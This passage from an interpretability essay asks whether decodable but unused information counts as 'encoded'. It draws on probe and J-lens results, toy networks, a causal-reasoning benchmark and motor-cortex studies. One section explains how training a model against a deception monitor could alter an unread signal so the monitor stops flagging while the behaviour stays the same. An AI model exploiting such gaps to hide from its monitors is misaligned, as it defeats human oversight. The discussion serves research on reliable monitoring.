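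For now, the lens is more useful for forming hypotheses about what an activation contains than for confirming them. When Opus 4.5 ignored some fabricated search results without explanation, the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" at those results. This suggests that the model had classified the results as an attempt to manipulate it, a hypothesis an investigator could then test separately.

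### Lens strength and probe accuracy

The J-lens is based on effects and a probe on information, but the two may still point to the same places. Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026), in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, tested this with GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which had to reason their way across a grid one move at a time. They collected several hundred tokens related to direction, such as "left" and its translations, and defined the *loudness* of an activation as the log of the total probability that the J-lens gives to them:

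loudness(h) = log Σ lens(h)_v, summed over direction tokens v

They then trained probes to predict which of the four moves the model would choose if its reasoning stopped at that token. Guessing scores 25%. To keep loudness out of the training data, the fairest comparison uses linear probes trained on random positions:

| Model | Accuracy at loud positions | Accuracy at random positions |
|---|---|---|
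| GPT-OSS-20B | 75.1% | 65.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 43.2% | 34.7% |

Training on loud positions widened the gap (80.0% against 60.9% in GPT-OSS). The pattern held after the researchers excluded direction words and their neighbours. It also held when they picked one position per sentence in GPT-OSS, so it isn't only due to loud positions coming late in the reasoning, when the model's choice is already fixed. Loudness for words about the grid's layout didn't predict accuracy on moves.

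Loudness was less useful for choosing a layer. In GPT-OSS, the loudest layer was close to the best one, but so was the middle of the network.

The lens couldn't replace the probe. Dimofte and colleagues took the lens's top-ranked move at the layer where direction words had the highest total, and in GPT-OSS that move was right 26.6% of the time, barely better than guessing. A high total for direction words indicates that the model is processing directions, but not which one it will choose.

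This connects the two standards, but only loosely. A probe can more easily decode a model's next move where an activation would, on average, make the model talk about directions. Dimofte and colleagues make no causal claims, and they didn't check whether the model uses the direction in activation space that their probe found. Their evidence also covers only one kind of information in one environment, because their probes for the grid's layout worked too poorly to provide a second test.

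There are clear exceptions. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python. The word "python" rose in the lens's ranking, but a probe for Python code, with its J-space part removed, hardly responded. The reverse happened with grammar. A sentence in the past tense raised the matching tense probe's response by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking. A researcher who probed only for concepts the lens ranked highly would have missed the tense signal.

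## Whether information that no later layer reads still counts

Someone who judges a layer by what can be decoded from it and someone who judges it by what later layers use could accept every measurement so far. They disagree about whether the layer encodes information that a probe can recover but no later layer reads, like the value in the i + j unit of the toy adding network. Those who think it does usually argue that something could read the information, such as the same network on other inputs or after more training.

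### Read on other inputs

Suppose we add a neuron to the toy network that computes max(0, (i + j) − 18), and add its output to the answer. The inputs are digits, so i + j never exceeds 18 and the neuron always outputs zero. Swapping the i + j unit's value between any two digit inputs still has no effect. But on the input (12, 9, 1), i + j is 21 and the neuron adds 3 to the answer. A researcher who tested only digits would call the unit causally inert, which is correct for digits.

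The choice of task matters in the same way. Baker and colleagues point out that the texture of a maze's walls matters to a rat looking for a good place to climb out, though it doesn't help a rat find its way through.

People who judge by use can accept this case. A smoke alarm is in use even in a year without a fire, because it would sound if there were one. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* has a similarly permissive definition, under which a classifier uses a variable if at least two of its values would lead to different predictions. Finding one change to the variable that alters a prediction is therefore enough to establish use, but use can't be ruled out just because many other changes had no effect.

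It is hard to decide which inputs to allow when judging whether later layers use a layer's information. Almost every direction in a transformer's residual stream affects some component if a researcher changes the activations far enough along it, so nearly everything counts as used if any input is allowed. A researcher who claims that a layer's information is unused needs to specify the range of inputs and the outputs the claim covers.

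### Available to later training

Fine-tuning a model for a new task requires only that the model hold the right information in a usable format. Baker and colleagues note that the original model need not have used that information. Instruction tuning may have drawn on existing information in this way for moral framing in Gemma.

Retraining only the toy network's output weights, so that it outputs i + j instead of the total, shows how training can pick up an inert unit. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for each output weight is:

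gradient = (output − target) × value of the unit

On the input (2, 5, 4), the output is initially 11 and the target is 7, so the gradient for the i + j unit's weight is 4 × 7 = 28. The unit has no effect on the output yet, but its value helps determine how the weights change. Gradient descent on many inputs eventually reaches weights of 1/3, 2/3 and −2/3. The output is then 7/3 + 22/3 − 8/3 = 7, and the i + j unit contributes the 7/3.

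The obvious reply is that the retrained network is a different network, and the original still didn't use the unit. The retrained network could also have produced i + j without the unit, using weights of 0, 1 and −1. So how easily a network can be retrained is poor evidence about what any particular unit encoded beforehand.

Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, tested how well information about a network can predict its response to further training. Truong trained one-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 97 and saved checkpoints. Truong then continued training from each checkpoint twice, once as normal and once with triple the usual weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights) for 200 steps. The response was the difference between the two runs in the logarithm of the test loss after 500 steps. It was very consistent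 across repeats with different batches of data. Differences between checkpoints accounted for 93% of the variance, and differences between repeats for only 7%.

Truong then summarised each checkpoint's weights, activations and gradients in 15 numbers. Within a training run, these numbers helped predict the response even after allowing for the loss and the overall size of the weights, though only modestly (R² between 0.10 and 0.18).

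Matching checkpoints from different runs worked less well. When Truong matched each checkpoint to a partner using the 15 numbers, the partners' responses were 16.1% closer than with matching on loss and weight size alone. But the improvement was at least as large in 30% of placebo tests, which shuffled the extra information in the 15 numbers between runs.

Similarity depends on every direction, as with Robbani's distances between demographic groups, while a probe can ignore the uninformative ones. Suppose two numbers describe each checkpoint, and only the second affects its response. The checkpoints (10, 0) and (11, 1) are close together but respond differently, while (10, 0) and (90, 0) are far apart but respond alike. A probe that uses the second number would still predict every response correctly.

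However, the failure to match checkpoints is weak evidence. When Truong added an artificial signal to check the test's sensitivity, the test detected it reliably only when it was about 7.7 times as strong as the signal measured in the real descriptors. The test could therefore easily miss a signal as weak as the one in the descriptors, although Truong considers insensitivity an unlikely explanation for the failure.

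The successful predictions don't settle the dispute either. Truong never changed any of the 15 numbers to see whether the response changed, so the numbers might only be correlated with whatever determines it. The numbers also describe the network as a whole, not what a layer holds about a particular input. So a researcher who wants to count unread information because training could use it later still has to show that training does use it.

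### Useful to an outside observer

A probe that monitors a model for deception needs to be accurate, but the model doesn't have to use the signal that the probe reads. The same is true of a brain-computer interface, which moves a cursor or a robotic arm according to someone's brain activity. Baker and colleagues suggest that activity that tracks an intended movement without driving any muscle could be an ideal signal for controlling such an arm.

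People who judge by use can reply that the word "decodable" already covers this, or that connecting the interface creates a new reader. The robotic arm's movements depend on the signal, so the combined system of brain and machine uses it even if the brain alone did not. A monitor that can halt a model is a reader in the same sense.

Even so, anyone who relies on a monitor has reason to care whether the network uses the signal. In *Cortical activity in the null space*, a commentary on a study of monkeys' motor cortex, Lebedev (2017) explains that decoders for brain-machine interfaces exploit any correlation between brain activity and movement, whatever its cause. These decoders typically fail when the task is very different from the one they were trained on, such as walking backwards instead of forwards.

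An unused signal can also drift without hurting the network's performance. Suppose further training updates only the toy network's incoming weights, and weight decay shrinks them by 0.1% at each step. The i + j unit has an output weight of zero, so its incoming weights get no gradient from the loss and keep shrinking. After 1,000 steps the unit's value has fallen to 37% of the original, so a monitor that used to read 7 now reads about 2.6. The i + j + k unit stays close to the true total, because shrinkage makes the network's answers wrong and training corrects it.

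Training a model against a monitor would probably make this worse. If the monitor reads a signal that later layers don't use, training can stop the monitor from flagging the model by changing that signal without changing the behaviour. If the behaviour depends on the signal, training has to change the behaviour too or route the information another way. A used signal is therefore safer to monitor, but still not fully reliable, because later layers may also override it.

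Unread activity can still be closely tied to activity that is read. In an experiment reported in *Constraints on neural redundancy*, a brain-computer interface read only two of ten dimensions of neural activity, and activity in those two predicted the distribution of activity in the other eight surprisingly well. An unread signal may therefore be a reliable monitor as long as this coupling lasts.

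There is also some evidence that unused patterns are harder to work with. Baker and colleagues cite research on macaques suggesting that the patterns suitable for controlling an interface are mostly well established already, presumably because the brain uses them.

### Causal Tongue-Tie

Unread information seems most worth counting when a probe can decode the right answer but the model gives the wrong one. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, for example, Ding and Zhang (2026) tested nine language models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 80 questions about cause and effect in which the evidence contradicts common sense. One is based on a story in which smoking prevents lung cancer. A linear probe on the last token of the prompt was 97% to 100% accurate, while the models' yes-or-no answers were right only 35% to 53% of the time.

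The models did much better when they had to choose between two arrows, one from cause to effect and one in the opposite direction. Ding and Zhang give figures for four models that chose correctly at least 95% of the time. They conclude that the models encode the right causal direction but often can't express it as "Yes" or "No".

But the probe and the yes-or-no answers may not have measured the same thing. The probe's training data paired each question about whether one event causes another with the reverse question, so a probe could do well by detecting which event is mentioned first, without any causal reasoning. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that their label for causal direction is partly confounded with the question's format.

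The reported accuracies support this suspicion. Several models' probes scored 99.4%, which is impossible on 80 questions because it would mean 79.5 correct answers. It does match 159 correct out of 160, and there would be 160 items if the probe had to classify each question in both orders. In Qwen2.5-7B, a probe was 98.8% accurate on ordinary commonsense questions by layer 4. That seems early for the model to have worked out what the evidence implies, but attention could already have copied the order of the events to the last token.

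The probe's accuracy also depends on how the questions are worded. Ding and Zhang wrote the questions in five ways, and a probe trained on any one version was at least 95% accurate on that version. On the other versions its accuracy averaged only 67%, and in several cases it was no better than guessing. A probe did transfer to another benchmark with invented words, but only at layer 24, which they chose after seeing the results. Its accuracy there was 84% and 91% on the benchmark's two parts. At layer 16, accuracy was 51% and 61%.

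The yes-or-no answers also don't seem to be based on common sense. A model that ignored the evidence and relied on common sense should do well on commonsense questions and badly on the others, but Qwen2.5-7B got 54% of the commonsense questions right and 50% of the others. Two of the nine models answered "Yes" to all 80 questions.

Ding and Zhang also wrote 144 questions that control the confound better and separate direct causes from common causes and mere correlations. The probe and Qwen2.5-14B's yes-or-no answers were both correct on all of them, so on these questions the probe revealed no knowledge that was missing from the model's answers.

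The interventions are also hard to interpret. Removing a direction that distinguishes the paired questions reduced the difference between the model's outputs on them by 96%, so the model does use something along that direction. But changing the activation's component along that direction had no detectable effect on accuracy, although the test could have missed effects smaller than about ten percentage points.

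Ding and Zhang also took 42 questions that Qwen2.5-7B got wrong and replaced the last token's activation with one from a question it got right. This corrected 24 answers, compared with 13 when they used an activation from a random question. But they made the replacement after the model's last layer, where only the unembedding step remains, so the patch just substituted the other question's answer.

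This looks more like separable inputs than hidden knowledge. The choice between arrows is the best evidence for knowledge, because the answers come from the model itself. But according to the description of the scoring, the correct arrow was option A, so a preference for A might explain part of the success. That preference can't be fixed, because Qwen2.5-7B was right less than 40% of the time when the correct answer was also option A but read "Yes, c causes e".

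If the arrow result holds up, it resembles the case of the extra neuron, because the model reads the information when the question takes one form but not another. People who judge by use would count the information as used. To show that a model has knowledge it can't express, researchers would need to test a probe on questions where the label varies independently of the wording, and still find a gap between the probe's accuracy and that of the model's answers.

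### Preparing a movement without making it

Brain activity can have no effect on one of its targets while another target depends on it. When a monkey knows where it will have to reach but must wait for a cue to start, activity in its motor cortex changes well before it moves. The motor cortex drives the muscles, so it's puzzling that the arm stays still.

In *Cortical activity in the null space* (2014), the study Lebedev commented on, Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues found that these changes largely cancel out. They treated muscle activity as a weighted sum of neural activity and estimated the weights from data recorded while the monkeys were moving. When they applied the same weights to activity from the waiting period, the sum hardly changed. They call patterns that change the sum "output-potent" and patterns that leave it unchanged "output-null". They also found evidence that the same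 mechanism limits how much preparatory activity passes from the premotor cortex to the primary motor cortex.

Suppose two neurons drive a muscle by the sum of their activity, a + b, measured relative to rest:

| | a | b | Muscle now, a + b | Difference, a − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing to reach right | 5 | −5 | 0 | 10 |
| Preparing to reach left | −5 | 5 | 0 | −10 |

The muscle receives nothing in either case. But if the circuit turns the difference into a movement once the go signal arrives, that difference determines which way the arm goes.

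Other work suggests that later motor-cortex activity does depend on the preparation. *Simultaneous motor preparation and execution in a last-moment reach correction task* cites experiments in which the state of the motor cortex at the go signal correlated with reaction time, and in which interrupting the preparatory activity delayed the movement. In the circuit model of *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation*, preparation sets the starting state from which the movement develops. The cancellation in that model needn't be perfect. Unless premature movement is penalized, some activity leaks out early in the preparation and the simulated hand drifts.

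Lebedev doubts that the weights correspond to real connections. Motor cortex and muscles might be correlated because they share an input, in which case the output-null patterns wouldn't show which activity can affect the muscles. He also cites earlier experiments by Georgopoulos and colleagues, in which a similar weighted sum already pointed towards the target during the delay. Kaufman's monkeys had to keep looking at the centre of the screen, while Georgopoulos's monkeys were free to look at the target. Eye position affects these neurons, so it could have distorted either result.

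Eye movements may work differently. Darlington and Lisberger (2020), in *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement*, studied a region of the monkey brain that helps the eyes follow a moving target. Preparatory activity there predicted the coming movement, and they consider this evidence against the output-null explanation. They propose that the region sets a gain, meaning how strongly the eyes respond to visual motion. The gain would be multiplied by the target's motion, so preparatory activity would produce no movement while the target is still, even if its own parts don't cancel. For example, with a gain of 3, the command would be 3 × 0 = 0.

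Whichever mechanism is right, an experimenter who measured only the muscles during the delay would have wrongly dismissed the preparatory activity as unused.

### Three ways to use the word

Researchers could settle the dispute over "encodes" by defining it as "decodable", by defining it as "used", or by stating each time which reader the information is encoded for. In Baker and colleagues' example of the third option, the retina can be said to represent an object's identity for the retina's owner, whose brain can extract it, but not for an eavesdropper with a weaker decoder.

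If Kaufman and colleagues are right about the motor cortex, the three ways of speaking give these answers about the waiting period:

| Meaning of "encodes" | Does the motor cortex encode the coming reach? | What this predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | Yes | A decoder can identify the reach on new trials |
| Used, measured by the muscles during the delay | No | Changing the preparatory pattern leaves the muscles still |
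| Used, measured by the later movement | Yes | Changing the preparatory pattern alters or delays the movement |
| Relative to a reader | Yes for later motor-cortex activity, no for the muscles | The muscles stay still during the delay, but the later movement changes |

These claims differ most in what they predict about interventions. Suppose an experimenter raises a by 5 and lowers b by 5 in the two-neuron example. The claim that the reach is decodable implies nothing about the movement. The claim that the reach is used, with no output named, is consistent with either an immediate twitch or a change in the later reach. The reader-relative claim predicts that the muscle will stay still and the later reach will change. It also predicts that raising both neurons by 5 will move the muscle at once.

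*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* comes close to making claims relative to a reader. It defines encoding in terms of a representation and a variable, makes decodability depend also on a family of decoders and an allowed error, and treats use as a property of the classifier. A reader-relative claim specifies the representation, the variable and the reader together, and should also give the range of inputs. The formalisation that groups activations by how a reader responds to them already gave different answers for different readers.

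We can say that the hidden layer encodes i + j for a probe that copies the i + j unit, and that the output layer doesn't read that unit. During retraining, the unit's value also affects the updates to the output weights. Both sides could accept all of this. A defender of decodability may still think it leaves something out, because the unit's value is i + j whether or not anything reads it, just as a closed book still has words in it. But people already know how to read the book's language, whereas the only established reader of this hidden layer is the output layer, which doesn't use the unit.

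Saying that a layer encodes information for a particular reader is clumsy, and it becomes trivial if any possible decoder counts as a reader, since "encoded for some possible probe" just means "decodable". It also doesn't settle which property a state represents when several properties always occur together. And in a large language model, researchers have rarely identified all the components that read a given layer, so the only reader they can name with confidence is often their own probe.
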